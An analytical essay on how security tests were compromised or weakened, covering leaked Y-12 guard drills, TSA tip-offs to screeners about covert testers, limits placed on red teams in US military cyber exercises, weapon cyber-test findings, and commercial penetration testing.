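The guards might have won even without the leak, because the simulation may have been too pessimistic. The drill was partly meant to check that. If the guards had known nothing in advance, their four wins would have been a good reason to revise the computer's assumptions. Because of the leak, nobody could tell whether the forecast was wrong or the guards had won because they were warned, and the site didn't get the realistic data it wanted for its security plan.

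### What guards said about earlier drills

The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors at Oak Ridge. Several said that contractor managers had been giving guards secret test information since the mid-1980s, including before reviews by the department's headquarters. Several companies held the guard contract over that period. Guards might learn which building and wall the attackers would assault, what they were after and whether they would stage a diversion. About three weeks before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, managers reportedly disclosed the target, the exact number of attackers and the location of the diversion, which left time to draw up a special plan.

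Witnesses also described how the defenders prepared. A guard would tail the mock attackers while they toured the site's buildings before a drill. Someone would park trucks where guards could shoot from behind them. Guards would train mainly to defend the building due for attack, sometimes using an unwritten plan that differed from the site's official one. These preparations would be useless against a real enemy who attacked a different building.

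Managers could also improve the defenders' odds without knowing the attack plan, so keeping it secret would not have prevented this. Witnesses said that managers replaced guards on the roster with better-prepared colleagues. Managers also armed the relief guards, who normally covered for people at medical appointments or physical training, and kept them on stand-by, which could add six or seven defenders to a shift.

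Witnesses also alleged that guards had tampered with the laser sensors that participants wore to register simulated fatal hits. They said guards had removed the batteries, put them in backwards, or covered the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline so that they could keep fighting after being hit. Newer equipment, bought in 2000, recorded data that could expose some of this tampering, but mud would still block its sensors, and nobody had analysed the data from the two tests that the inspectors reviewed.

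All of this was testimony, and the inspectors found no documents that supported or refuted it. The witnesses knew of none either. Witnesses had named two employees of the guard contractor, Wackenhut Services, but both denied ever passing on secret information. They said the company trained guards on the site's weakest areas, which the tests also targeted, so a guard who didn't know this might assume that someone had leaked the plan.

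That is a reasonable explanation for training that focused on one building, but it does not explain how guards could have known the exact number of attackers, and it does not address the sensors. One of the two said that guards had tampered with the equipment years earlier, and that management had taken corrective action when it caught someone. Another Wackenhut official had admitted to the department that past tests had used stand-by guards. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found the witnesses "credible and compelling", but the evidence for a pattern going back nearly 20 years is weaker than the evidence about June 2003 and does not show how many drills were affected.

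### A contractor that helped to plan its own tests

Wackenhut, which had guarded Oak Ridge since January 2000, supplied the defenders for the drills and helped plan them in detail. Its fee depended partly on the department's evaluation of its performance, so it had a financial interest in the results of tests it helped design.

The inspectors recommended that the department reconsider this double role and put stronger barriers between the planners and the defenders. They also wanted officials to consider the findings when setting the fee, and to check whether compromised drills had distorted earlier judgements of the guard force. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for Y-12, agreed.

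Wackenhut had already introduced a remedy for the use of stand-by guards. Someone would take a "snapshot" of where the guards were at a given moment, and the exercise would begin with people in those positions. This prevents managers from adding defenders at the last minute, but they could still strengthen the whole shift if they knew in advance when the snapshot would happen.

### The test paper in the patrol car

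In 2012 the department had another chance to separate the testers from the people being tested. On 28 July intruders reached the building at Y-12 that holds highly enriched uranium, and the department sent its Office of Health, Safety and Security to inspect the guard force. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August, one of the office's inspectors found a copy of a written test that a sample of the guards were due to take the next day. It was in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him.

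The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how the test questions reached the guards. The inspecting office had e-mailed an encrypted draft to "Trusted Agents", people allowed to see test material in advance, at the local federal office and at B&W, the company that ran the plant. It asked them whether the questions suited the site. B&W forwarded the draft to a manager at the guard contractor, WSI-Oak Ridge, who was not a Trusted Agent. That manager passed it to two officers, and one of them e-mailed it to the shift captains as a training aid. Captains and lieutenants then sent it further down the ranks, with answers.

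The guard contractor's staff all denied intending to cheat. Supervisors said they had not noticed the heading that marked the document as a test, but the investigators did not believe them. The officer who sent the document to the captains had warned them against leaving the questions "lying around" or letting a guard "have these in hand during an audit".

The contractor's formal response to B&W included a second copy of the officer's e-mail that lacked the words about the audit. The officer said he had deleted them because he feared that people would misunderstand. He said he had then decided not to use the altered version and must have printed it by mistake. The investigators could not determine whether this was an error or a cover-up. The contractor fired him because it believed he had not been fully truthful about what happened.

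Officials also disagreed about the cause. The National Nuclear Security Administration blamed a contractor official for abusing the Trusted Agent arrangement. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General thought the more basic fault was that the inspecting office depended on contractors to check questions about their own work. The federal security official at Y-12 had not considered it his job to comment on the test, and officials at many other sites lacked the knowledge to do so. The inspector general has the better argument, because the contractors would still have had the questions even if stricter handling of e-mail had stopped this leak.

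The inspecting office rewrote the test and began using e-mails that recipients could not forward. In at least one later case, it checked the questions in person. A senior B&W official said he had handled test material the same way at another high-security site, so similar leaks may have gone unnoticed elsewhere.

### San Francisco's cameras

Airport screeners deal with thousands of strangers a day, which ought to make it easier to keep a test secret. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, sends undercover staff through checkpoints with hidden weapons or dummy bombs. The inspector general of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs separate tests.

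At San Francisco airport, a private company, Covenant Aviation Security, supplied the screeners under TSA supervision. On 6 February 2003 a security breach forced the airport to evacuate its largest terminal, disrupted more than 40 flights and cost an estimated $800,000. Later that month television journalists tested the checkpoints without authorisation. The TSA's deputy director at the airport responded by having staff tell the control room whenever a covert test began, so that it could warn the checkpoint supervisors.

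The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) describes how, between August 2003 and May 2004, control room staff followed testers through the airport on surveillance cameras while others tracked them on foot. Staff then broadcast the testers' descriptions and locations to the checkpoints before the testers arrived.

TSA managers said they wanted the control room to be able to react at once to a breach. That is sensible, and following a tester is good practice for following an intruder. But the control room could have practised without telling the screeners, whose alertness was being tested.

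The managers denied ordering the broadcasts and blamed any such warnings on the contractor. Covenant's staff gave the investigators evidence that a member of TSA management had given the orders verbally. In May 2004 a Covenant employee in the control room refused to pass on any more descriptions and urged the company to intervene, and Covenant stopped the practice. Checkpoint supervisors still learned whenever a test was starting until January 2005. After that, control-room staff could know about a test but could not tell the supervisors.

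AviationPros' *Most fake bombs missed by screeners* (2007) describes leaked TSA results from 2006, in which screeners missed about 75% of hidden bomb materials at Los Angeles, about 60% at Chicago O'Hare and only about 20% at San Francisco. Clark Kent Ervin, the first inspector general of DHS, suggested tip-offs as a possible reason for San Francisco's result in his testimony to Congress, *Statement of Clark Kent Ervin Before the House Homeland Security Committee* (2007). His own teams had found no appreciable difference between private and federal screeners.

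The leaked document, as quoted from press coverage in Schneier (2007), *New TSA Report*, gave another explanation, which was that San Francisco's screeners were tested several times a day and this made them more suspicious and better at recognising bomb parts. The dates favour this explanation, because the known tip-offs had ended by January 2005 and Ervin gave no evidence that they had resumed. The surprising score at Y-12 led to a specific finding about who had seen what, but there was no such finding for San Francisco's 2006 score.

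### Gossip at Jackson

A tip-off can also spread from one airport to another. According to AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* (2007), the DHS inspector general found that in February 2004 TSA employees told screeners at Jackson, Mississippi, the undercover testers' sex and race, the type of weapons they carried and where in their bags they hid them.

A TSA spokesman said that Jackson screeners on temporary duty at two nearby airports, Hattiesburg and Meridian, had seen the testers at work and talked about it when they returned. The inspector general wrote that he could not identify the source "with absolute certainty", but that the information had reached people "at all levels" of the TSA at Jackson (Picayune Item, *Report says Jackson TSA employees cheated on inspections*, 2007). Even if the spokesman was right about the source, some managers knew of the leak,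 and the tests went ahead. The TSA has since stopped testing neighbouring airports at roughly the same time.

### The e-mail of 28 April 2006

Two years later, a warning about airport security testers went to TSA staff across the country. The DHS inspector general was testing 14 airports between 24 April and 14 July 2006, and his team was at the third, Jacksonville in Florida, when airline security staff began circulating a description of the testers. The TSA's director in Minneapolis forwarded the description to NetHub, a headquarters unit that sent information to airports. At 2.51 p.m. on 28 April, NetHub sent it to about 388 TSA users under the title "Notice of Possible Security Test".

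The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) reproduces the message, which described two people from the Department of Transportation or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who were trying to get past security and put bombs on aircraft. They changed the dates on boarding passes, and the woman, who was white, carried an identity card with a photograph of an Asian woman. The head of TSA security operations had not approved the message and recalled it within 14 minutes. At least 187 people received it anyway, including four at three airports that were still to be tested.

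The TSA's administrator, Kip Hawley, told a congressional committee in November 2007 that there had been "no tip off and no cheating" and that the message's sender had known nothing about the inspector general's tests (TSA, 2007). According to AviationPros' *TSA* (2007), Hawley said the message went out because terrorists might have been posing as transport officials. Government Executive's *TSA chief denies screeners tipped to security testing* reports that he acknowledged a mistake but not a breach of integrity. The agency also argued that airport police had spread the warning first, and that the tests concerned the airports rather than the TSA's own operations.

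The DHS Office of Inspector General replied that it had briefed the TSA before the tests and that the agency knew its screeners would be tested. If the TSA had believed that impostors with false papers were trying to put bombs on aircraft, it would have told the FBI, the air marshals or its own intelligence staff, but it told none of them. The message also referred openly to government testing. The inspector general concluded that the TSA had known the testing was authorised.

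This argument is stronger against the senior officials than against the NetHub manager who handled the message. The manager said he thought it described unauthorised testing by outsiders, and he had asked a superior's assistant for approval before forwarding it, so he may simply have made a mistake. But the head of security operations knew about the inspector general's tests. If he recalled the message because it exposed them, he had good reason to say so, since the testers could then have changed their methods or personnel for the remaining 11 airports. If he thought the testers were impostors, withdrawing the warning without explanation made no sense. Neither he nor the TSA's liaison with the testers, who also knew of the message, told the inspector general.

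Someone at an airport has to know about a covert test, if only to keep the police from shooting the tester, so some notice is legitimate. The inspector general therefore decided to keep notifying each airport's federal security director and the airport police, but asked them not to tell anyone else.

### When a warning makes no difference

A warning may not raise the score. Ervin told Congress that people who had seen the 2006 test results called them dismal. Firmer evidence comes from the FAA's own Red Team, a small group that tested airport security before the TSA existed. In August 1999 its manager told agents to contact the FAA's local security managers before testing automated baggage scanners. He said this saved money, because agents had often arrived to find the scanners out of service. Bogdan Dzakovic, a member of the team, alleged that the real purpose was to protect the airlines.

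The Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, passed Dzakovic's complaint to the Department of Transportation. The department's inspector general compared the results before and after the change and found no appreciable difference, though the failure rate rose slightly. The comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of the change. Dzakovic said that most agents had ignored the instruction and that the team had switched to test objects that were harder to recognise.

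The notice also gave no exact time and went to FAA employees who did not operate the scanners. A screener at San Francisco who heard a description of the next tester in the queue had far more useful information. The inspector general found gross mismanagement but did not confirm Dzakovic's allegation that officials had deliberately suppressed bad results. The team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence, and airport security had shown no lasting improvement.

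### Airport-run tests against independent ones

A leak at one airport is weak evidence of how much scores were inflated nationwide. *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, provides better evidence because it compares two groups of testers who used the same scenarios.

Local TSA staff ran many of the covert tests of screeners at their own airports. In 2015 an outside contractor repeated the tests, and the screeners did worse. The TSA concluded that the airports' earlier results had probably overstated performance, partly because local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret. It then told airports to vary test times and to recruit testers from elsewhere. It also sent headquarters teams to repeat some of the local tests. If the local and headquarters detection rates differed by more than a set number of percentage points,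 managers treated the local results as suspect.

The auditors analysed about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018, grouped into three six-month periods. In every period, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than the airport teams did, and the gap exceeded the TSA's limit. This was true whether testers hid the item on their bodies or in their bags. In tests of checked baggage, the gap stayed within the limit. The government keeps the rates and the limit secret, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was. Officials said the gap was generally narrowing.

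Checkpoint screeners scored better on local tests, and the auditors saw some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests routinely stood at the checkpoint while they took place. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because staff always hid the dummy weapon in the same bag. Screeners could recognise a test even when nobody meant to tip them off.

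Some local tests may also have been easier. About 80 airport teams built their own dummy bombs and packed their own bags, using some materials they bought themselves. The auditors could not separate this from the effect of poor secrecy. The checked-baggage results are only weak evidence, because easy-to-spot bombs should have raised those scores too, but machines do more of the detecting there. The FAA's older tests had a similar difference. Its local offices, to be fair to the airlines, put dummy bombs in uncluttered bags where an X-ray operator could easily see them, while its Red Team hid them among other objects (Office of Special Counsel).

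The TSA reported the airport-run scores every quarter to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, as a measure of screeners' performance. In 2018 the TSA began to judge airport directors on how closely their local results matched those of the headquarters teams. A director then gained nothing from an inflated local score if a headquarters team exposed it, but had a new reason to want to know when that team was coming.

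After the audit, the TSA reviewed its data and concluded that neither the airport teams' results nor the headquarters teams' were reliable enough for national analysis, so the lower rates were not necessarily the true ones. The TSA had stopped using headquarters tests as a check in December 2018. In March 2020 it introduced Index Testing, which uses specially trained teams, identical test items and a documented method for choosing airports. GAO accepted this and closed all nine of its recommendations.

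A separate TSA office, Inspection, already limited leaks by telling the airport's federal director about a test only immediately before it began. Its teams also tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because they had found no reliable way to stop screeners at one checkpoint from warning the others. The four consecutive attacks at Y-12 had given guards a similar chance to talk.

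### How the cases came to light

The Y-12 manager could recognise an implausible score in 2003 because he had a forecast to compare it with. The score was also easy to spot because the guards had defeated every attack. If they had lost one of the two attacks that the computer predicted they would lose, the result might have been attributed to good performance. Checking for suspicious scores is therefore likely to expose careless cheating more often than moderate cheating.

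The testers at San Francisco seem not to have noticed that cameras were following them. A screener revealed the tracking in a letter to Covenant and the TSA in November 2004, six months after the broadcasts had stopped. The TSA's internal affairs office found some merit in two of the screener's six allegations and referred the matter to the inspector general, who published his findings in October 2006. By then the screener had sued for wrongful dismissal.

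The Jackson case took longer. A dozen current and former airport workers described security problems to a local newspaper, the *Clarion-Ledger*, in 2006, more than two years after the tip-off. The TSA dismissed the allegations. One worker complained that investigators were pretending his proof did not exist, according to Jackson Free Press' *feds criticism of airport security without merit*. The inspector general left the case to the TSA's own inspectors and took it up only after Bennie Thompson, a congressman from Mississippi, asked twice.

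The DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA's Management of Aviation Security Activities at Jackson-Evers International* (2008) also covers five other airports. The inspector general did not suggest that the problems were prevalent across the TSA, but the public summary leaves out the detailed findings, so the public cannot judge how common tip-offs were. Thompson complained that "all the stuff that has meat to it is classified", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Lawmaker wants more info on TSA's covert testing* (2008). The inspector general began investigating the 2006 e-mail at Thompson's request in November 2007, more than a year after the last of the 14 airport tests was due.

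Fear of retaliation keeps some potential witnesses from speaking. Dzakovic named someone who could support part of his account of the FAA's Red Team, but that person withdrew from an anonymous telephone interview for that reason.

Only the 2012 leak at Y-12 was discovered before the compromised test took place, because an outside inspector happened to be riding in the right patrol car. In 2015, a contractor repeated the airport tests and showed, without relying on luck or a witness, that the local scores were too high. The retests could not show who had warned the screeners or whether the warnings were deliberate.

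## Limits on attackers in US military cyber exercises

A commander who hosts a cyber red team can avoid a bad result, even without advance warning, by forbidding the attack that would produce it. This happens openly in US military exercises. The Pentagon's testing office has complained since at least 2014 that red teams break into networks and then seldom get permission to do what a real enemy would do next.

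### Who decides what the attackers may do

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of how new weapons perform in realistic conditions. Since fiscal 2003, Congress has also required it to use major exercises to assess whether military missions can survive cyber attacks. The exercises belong to the individual services or to the combatant commands, which direct American operations in a region, such as the Pacific, or a field, such as transport.

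The test office, DOT&E, pays for the red teams, which come from the services and from agencies such as the NSA, and for specialists to record and analyse the results. But a red team may not operate on a network without "ground rules" that authorise it. In its *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2015, the office complained that each event, network and team needed its own rules, and that drafting them had delayed tests. The command or service that runs the exercise, known as the exercise authority, decides how much damage the attackers may do, so it sets the limits on a test of its own defences.

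An attack can have consequences in an exercise without disabling anything real. According to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for fiscal 2023, specialists on the red side work out how a break-in would affect the mission, and the control group adds that effect to the scenario. If the red team gets into a supply database, for instance, the controllers might tell the staff that a fuel shipment has gone to the wrong port.

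Some commands also let red teams work on their networks all year, since a real intruder would not confine an attack to a two-week exercise. The Pacific, Strategic and Cyber Commands approved standing ground rules for this in fiscal 2014. The next year, a team working under such rules found an important weakness in networks that supported Pacific Command, helped to repair it and checked that the repair held. By fiscal 2021 the office was paying for year-round work at six commands, but had so few planners and operators that it called the work more "part-time" than persistent.

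### What commands allowed from 2014 to 2025

DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2014 (which ended on 30 September 2014) noted that exercise authorities had become more permissive. Red teams could usually break in and copy information, and a few exercises let them alter data or block access to a service. But the authorities usually stopped the mock enemy from using the information the red team had stolen.

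The following year the red teams were "frequently in a position" to degrade missions, but exercise authorities "seldom permitted" them to attack as an advanced adversary would. Authorities also often refused to let the mock enemy launch physical attacks based on stolen data. For example, a red team might learn where a headquarters planned to move, but the mock enemy would not be allowed to fire simulated missiles at the new location.

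Defences improved over the same period. In 2014, red teams playing only beginner or intermediate attackers put many missions at risk. One of their few failures that year was in the exercise Turbo Challenge, where Transportation Command's defenders detected an attack quickly and stopped it. DOT&E reported in its *Cybersecurity* chapter for fiscal 2017 that defenders had become more likely to notice intruders since 2014, and that red teams were finding it harder to get in. The networks that did best were small and typically had at least one defender for every few hundred accounts. Red teams still moved easily and unnoticed around the air force's network, which had about 800,000 users.

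Towards the end of the decade, DOT&E recorded more cases of red teams struggling to enter networks or keep their access, though it estimated that potential adversaries were improving at least as fast. By fiscal 2022, red teams at two or more commands could not make progress even when the command gave them initial access. In 2023, however, red teams that got past the outer defences generally succeeded, although those defences were effective at most of the commands and services assessed.

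These improvements are credible because they concern breaking in, the part of an attack that commands let red teams attempt. The red teams' growing difficulty in doing so is evidence about the defences, although it may partly reflect the loss of skilled attackers. The exercises produced much less evidence about whether a headquarters could keep working after an attack disabled something it needed.

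In 2011 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commands to include realistic cyber conditions in all major exercises. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for fiscal 2022 reviews ten years of this policy. It reports that most exercise authorities had come to allow some hostile cyber activity, and some commands gave red teams longer on their networks, but they still seldom permitted effects that would put leaders and operators under real stress. DOT&E concluded that it had "limited data" on whether forces could continue their missions against an advanced attacker.

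In 2023 several commands, most prominently Indo-Pacific Command, began to replace "training exercises" with "mission rehearsals", in which staff practised their wartime tasks against a more capable enemy. In May 2024 the Pentagon issued a document on the scope and authorities of cyber red teams (Edwards, 2024, *Pentagon Defines Scope, Authorities of Cyber Red Teams*). Yet DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still describes commands as "cautious" about events that might interfere with training. They allowed controlled, low-impact effects.

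The total number of events makes the change look larger than it was. The office listed 49 in fiscal 2022 and 72 in fiscal 2025, but these included physical break-ins, tabletop games and reviews of individual tools. Only 13 events in 2022 and 16 in 2025 were assessments of how cyber attacks affected missions during an exercise.

Navy ships reported more cyber incidents during red-team attacks in 2025, but this improvement is also hard to interpret. The office credited a defence team on board and the planned responses that the team circulated before each assessment. Ships may not report as well in an ordinary week if crews don't keep those instructions at hand between assessments.

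### Why the office warned of false confidence

In 2014 DOT&E warned that participants might have a "false sense of security" because nobody had disrupted their missions, and it repeated the warning in 2017. In its *Cyber Assessment Program* chapter for fiscal 2021, DOT&E reported that every exercise it assessed had a red team, but that participants seldom experienced realistic effects and this led to false confidence "by warfighters and leadership alike".

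The office reasons that people who have never lost a system in training will be slow to recognise an attack and won't have practised a response. This seems right, but it is an inference from the training conditions, not a measurement of anyone's confidence. Having a red team could even make the problem worse, because staff who finish an exercise after a week of "cyber attack" have more reason to feel secure than staff who know nobody attacked them.

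### Whether the commanders' reasons are good enough

Whether these restrictions are legitimate depends on their purpose, their disclosure and the conclusions drawn from the exercises. The commanders had several plausible purposes.

The most obvious reason for these limits is safety. Exercises use networks that also carry real military business, so an attack that shuts down a server could interrupt a real operation. The test office called the resulting limits "understandable" in 2014. But safety is a reason to limit only attacks that could do real damage. Even then, controllers can simulate the loss of a server, and a red team can attack a cyber range, which is a separate network built for practice. Safety also doesn't explain why the mock enemy could not use stolen plans, since using them in a simulated missile strike would not endanger any network.

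That refusal can only be justified by the needs of training. Exercise authorities told the office they feared that cyber attacks would distract from other training aims or make them impossible to achieve. The office accepted that time was short, writing in 2017 that a five-day exercise was barely long enough to confirm that a force could do its basic, non-cyber work. A headquarters that lost its communications on the first morning might have little left to practise. The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 defended refloating their fleet in the same way.

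Federal spending cuts added to the pressure by reducing the number of exercises suitable for assessment in 2013 and 2014. A command with fewer exercises has to fit more training into each one.

These are good reasons to restrict attackers in a single exercise, and a commander would have them even if nobody else ever saw the result. They explain more than a decade of restrictions less well, because a command can plan around a problem it expects every year. In 2017 the office suggested reserving part of each major exercise for a realistic attack, which would leave the rest for everything else.

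The test office handles disclosure and the wording of its conclusions well. It has told the public that commands limited the attacks and that it therefore cannot say whether missions would survive. But the detailed reports on each command are classified, so outsiders cannot see what each commander refused or whether the reasons applied in that case. A commander who mainly feared embarrassment could also cite safety and training, though the public record contains no proof that any did. The restrictions therefore look legitimate to outsiders, provided that nobody cites a completed exercise as proof that a command can fight through a serious cyber attack.

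### An explicit objective of fighting through an attack

In response, the office proposed that surviving a cyber attack should be one of the aims of an exercise. In fiscal 2021 it urged the Joint Staff to include realistic cyber stress in every major exercise, and in 2022 it recommended that each one have a "fight-through objective", which would require participants to detect the attack, respond and carry on with the mission.

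Making it an official training aim to fight through a cyber attack addresses the commanders' main objection, which is that such attacks get in the way of their other training aims. A commander who refused the attack would then fail to meet one of the aims. Indo-Pacific Command's rehearsals suggest that commanders will accept harder attacks when they want to practise for the war they expect.

But the chairman's 2011 order required something similar, and six years later the office had seen few commands show that they could fight through a major attack. A new objective could have as little effect if the command also decides how severe the attack will be, because the command could meet it by surviving a mild attack. Someone outside the command would have to set a minimum severity, such as the loss of a named system for a whole day. The objective also would not lengthen a five-day exercise or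 supply more attackers.

### Weapons that failed even limited tests

The test office also oversees cyber tests of individual weapons, in which the tested party is the programme office that manages the weapon's development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) examined reports of tests carried out between 2012 and 2017, and found that nearly all the major systems that underwent operational testing had weaknesses that could endanger their missions.

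The attackers rarely needed advanced methods. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Several teams could look up passwords on the internet because nobody had changed the defaults after installing commercial software. One team displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Another team repeatedly restarted a system, but the system's operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system's intrusion alarm worked but was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it.

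Most of the tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and outside circumstances cut one to 41 hours. Testers generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and did not look for counterfeit parts. In one test, they could not attack a contractor's corporate network that the weapon depended on. In another, they could not use classified networks. A third took place in a laboratory with simulated outside connections.

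GAO accepted that there were practical reasons for such limits. The limits also make the failures more alarming, because the systems failed against attackers who had little time and few permitted methods.

### Officials who dismissed the results

Some programme officials argued that the tests were too hard. They complained that testers received more information and access than an enemy would have, or that testers asked the programme office to describe the system's design. Test organisations and NSA officials replied that real attackers do not have the testers' deadlines and budgets. Inside information saves testers the months that a capable enemy would spend gathering it.

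This is a good reply when the feared enemy is a foreign intelligence service, but it doesn't settle every case. GAO described one system that kept out remote attackers and failed only against insiders and people with physical access. A report on that system should make this distinction clear, because it could give some reassurance to a reader worried about attacks over the internet. The officials' objection is much weaker when the flaw is a default password that anyone can look up. GAO did not match the officials' complaints to particular findings, so readers cannot tell how many were justified.

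Dismissing a result as unrealistic has the same effect as restricting the test beforehand, because either way the weakness is left out of the judgement about whether the weapon is secure. Failing to repair a known weakness is worse. In one case, a programme had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and a later team used the same weaknesses to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution but had not put it in place, and blamed a contractor error. Another team exploited 10 weaknesses that earlier assessments had identified.

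Many officials GAO interviewed believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never undergone a cyber assessment. Officials at one agency could cite no test results and instead listed the security controls they had installed. GAO chose the nine programme offices it interviewed for variety, so their views may not be typical. Even so, the interviews gave more direct evidence of false confidence than the test office's exercises did.

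### Deliberate avoidance and shortages of skill

The test office and the services' test agencies told GAO that, before about 2014, programme offices had tried to avoid cyber assessments. This is the clearest sign of deliberate avoidance in the record, although it comes from the testers, not the offices they accused. The motive may have been less cynical than it sounds, because the Pentagon had not given most of these programmes any cyber requirements, and their managers thought it unfair to be judged against a standard nobody had set. Many people in the department also didn't believe cyber security applied to weapons at all.

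In August 2014 the test office responded with procedures that called for two stages of testing. In the first, testers work with the programme to find weaknesses, which it can then repair. In the second, a red team attacks while a military unit tries to use the system for its mission. Congress later required the Pentagon to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every major weapon system by the end of 2019.

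Other gaps came from contracts rather than reluctant programme managers. The Pentagon's contracts with commercial cloud companies did not let it independently test the companies' own infrastructure, even where it held classified data. By 2023 newer contracts required such tests, but the office was still urging the Pentagon and the companies to carry them out.

The shortage of attackers has worsened throughout the period. Private firms were hiring away red-team members by 2015, and after the pandemic they could also offer remote work. By 2023 the teams had lost many of their experienced and most expert operators. In fiscal 2021 the office compared its red teams with advanced adversaries and found that the teams most often lacked time on the network, good tools, suitable techniques and a coherent plan of attack. It also listed unrealistic rules of engagement as a problem.

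The point where an attack stopped helps to show whether the exercise authority held the red team back or the team was too weak to continue. If the authority forbids a team that has reached a critical system to go further, more staff would not have changed the outcome. Such refusals were the usual complaint in 2015. If the team never gets in, the defences may be good or the team may be poor. Both explanations were possible in 2025, when the office reported that red teams were finding it harder to gain and keep access and also needed more resources. A clean result from an understaffed red team is therefore ambiguous even if the command imposed no limits.

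### The 2025 cuts to the test office

The office that recorded all this became much smaller in 2025. On 27 May Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered it to shed functions he called redundant, non-essential and not required by law (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). The order left 30 civilians, 15 military staff and a senior executive to lead them. Before the order, the office had 94 employees according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), or 118 civilians according to CBS News.

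The order also ended the office's contractor support, which had filled gaps in the staff's expertise, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year; the office's annual cost was about $377 million. The red teams belong to the services and other agencies, so the order did not directly reduce their staff. But the test office had paid for their work in exercises and had used outside research centres and companies to help the teams imitate advanced attackers.

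Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might lower the quality of the Pentagon test office's second opinions without affecting safety. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reported that Democratic lawmakers Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous". The dispute continued into August 2026, when Senator Warren's office (2026) issued a letter about a GAO review of the test office.

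The cuts cannot explain the older problems. Four months before the cuts, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported the office's own warning that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against new threats, including cyber attacks. The number of cyber assessments in fiscal 2025 shows no effect from the cuts, but about two-thirds of that year had passed before the order, and the number would not show whether the analysis had become less thorough.

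In July 2025, within weeks of the cuts, the office stopped overseeing operational tests of the Over-the-Horizon Weapon System, a ship-launched missile. It will no longer assess how well the missile would withstand a cyber attack, although the navy still plans to finish its own operational testing in fiscal 2027. The office did not attribute this decision to the cuts, and it also stops overseeing programmes for routine reasons. In the same month it stopped overseeing a class of navy refuelling ships because their tests were complete, though the missile's tests were unfinished. The office has not yet published its report on fiscal 2026, its first full year with the smaller staff.

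## Announced inspections and purchased penetration tests

A company that buys a penetration test has more control over it than a commander has over a military cyber exercise they host. The commander can limit what the red team does, but the Pentagon's test office writes its own account of the result. The company picks the testers, pays them, agrees the scope and dates with them, and receives a report that it can keep private. A US military base can't choose who inspects its network, but it has often known months in advance when the inspectors would arrive.

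### Who asks for a test and who reads the report

Companies often buy a test because a customer wants one. For *No Silver Bullet* (2025), Asadi, Biering and colleagues interviewed 16 people at 15 small and medium-sized Danish software firms about how they convince business customers that they are secure, then held a workshop with six of them. Some large customers demanded penetration test reports. One supplier said that about a third of its clients asked for updated reports every year.

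Misha Newman, head of penetration testing at the British consultancy 6point6, told the technology site The Stack that insurers also ask about penetration tests when they set a premium. Newman sells tests and has a reason to overstate demand, but the claim is plausible.

Many of these readers can't judge what they receive. One Danish supplier found that customers stopped asking questions once they saw a big accounting firm's name on an audit report. Another asked customers about the security questionnaires they had sent and found that the customers didn't understand their own questions. Such readers are unlikely to notice if a penetration test leaves out the most important server.

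A third supplier had followed ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, without seeking the formal certificate. It wanted to avoid the cost, and also the risk of losing the certificate later and appearing to have got worse. A firm that only says it complies can go on presenting its documents. Suppliers have the same reason to prefer a private test report, which they can withhold after a bad year unless their customers insist on seeing every one.

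Buyers may not be able to judge the tests either. Knowles and colleagues interviewed 32 sellers, 15 buyers and nine people from overseeing bodies, with two people belonging to two groups. The smallest buyers had the best opinion of the reports, while larger ones, which usually had more expertise of their own, saw much more variation in quality. One buyer said that a report was often just the output of an automatic scanner saved as a PDF. Sellers complained that buyers chose mainly on price and could end up with a less rigorous test than they needed. Sellers have an interest in saying this, but if they are right, a buyer who wants a clean result might get a weak test by accepting the cheapest bid, without having to ask for one.

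Outside checks on testing firms were weak when the study came out in 2016. Under Britain's CHECK scheme, officials reviewed reports and audited each firm once a year. For the audit, the firm submitted two examples of work that best showed its technical ability, so the auditors would learn little about its ordinary work. CREST, an industry body that certifies testing firms, did not audit reports, and two of the sellers thought it should.

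### How much testing the money buys

The phrase "independently tested" covers very different amounts of work. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023) reports interviews with 12 professional testers, from roughly Central Europe, who described these typical assignments.

| Type of test | Testers | Days of effort | Hidden from the defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessment (a broad search, mainly for known flaws) | 1 | 2–4 | Not usually |
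| Penetration test (a deeper attack on a single target) | 1–2 | 5–10 | Optional |
| Internal network test (starts from inside the network) | 1–2 | 7–10 | Optional |
| Test of industrial control systems | 1–2 | 7–10 | Never |
| Red-team exercise | 3–4 | 30 or more | Always |

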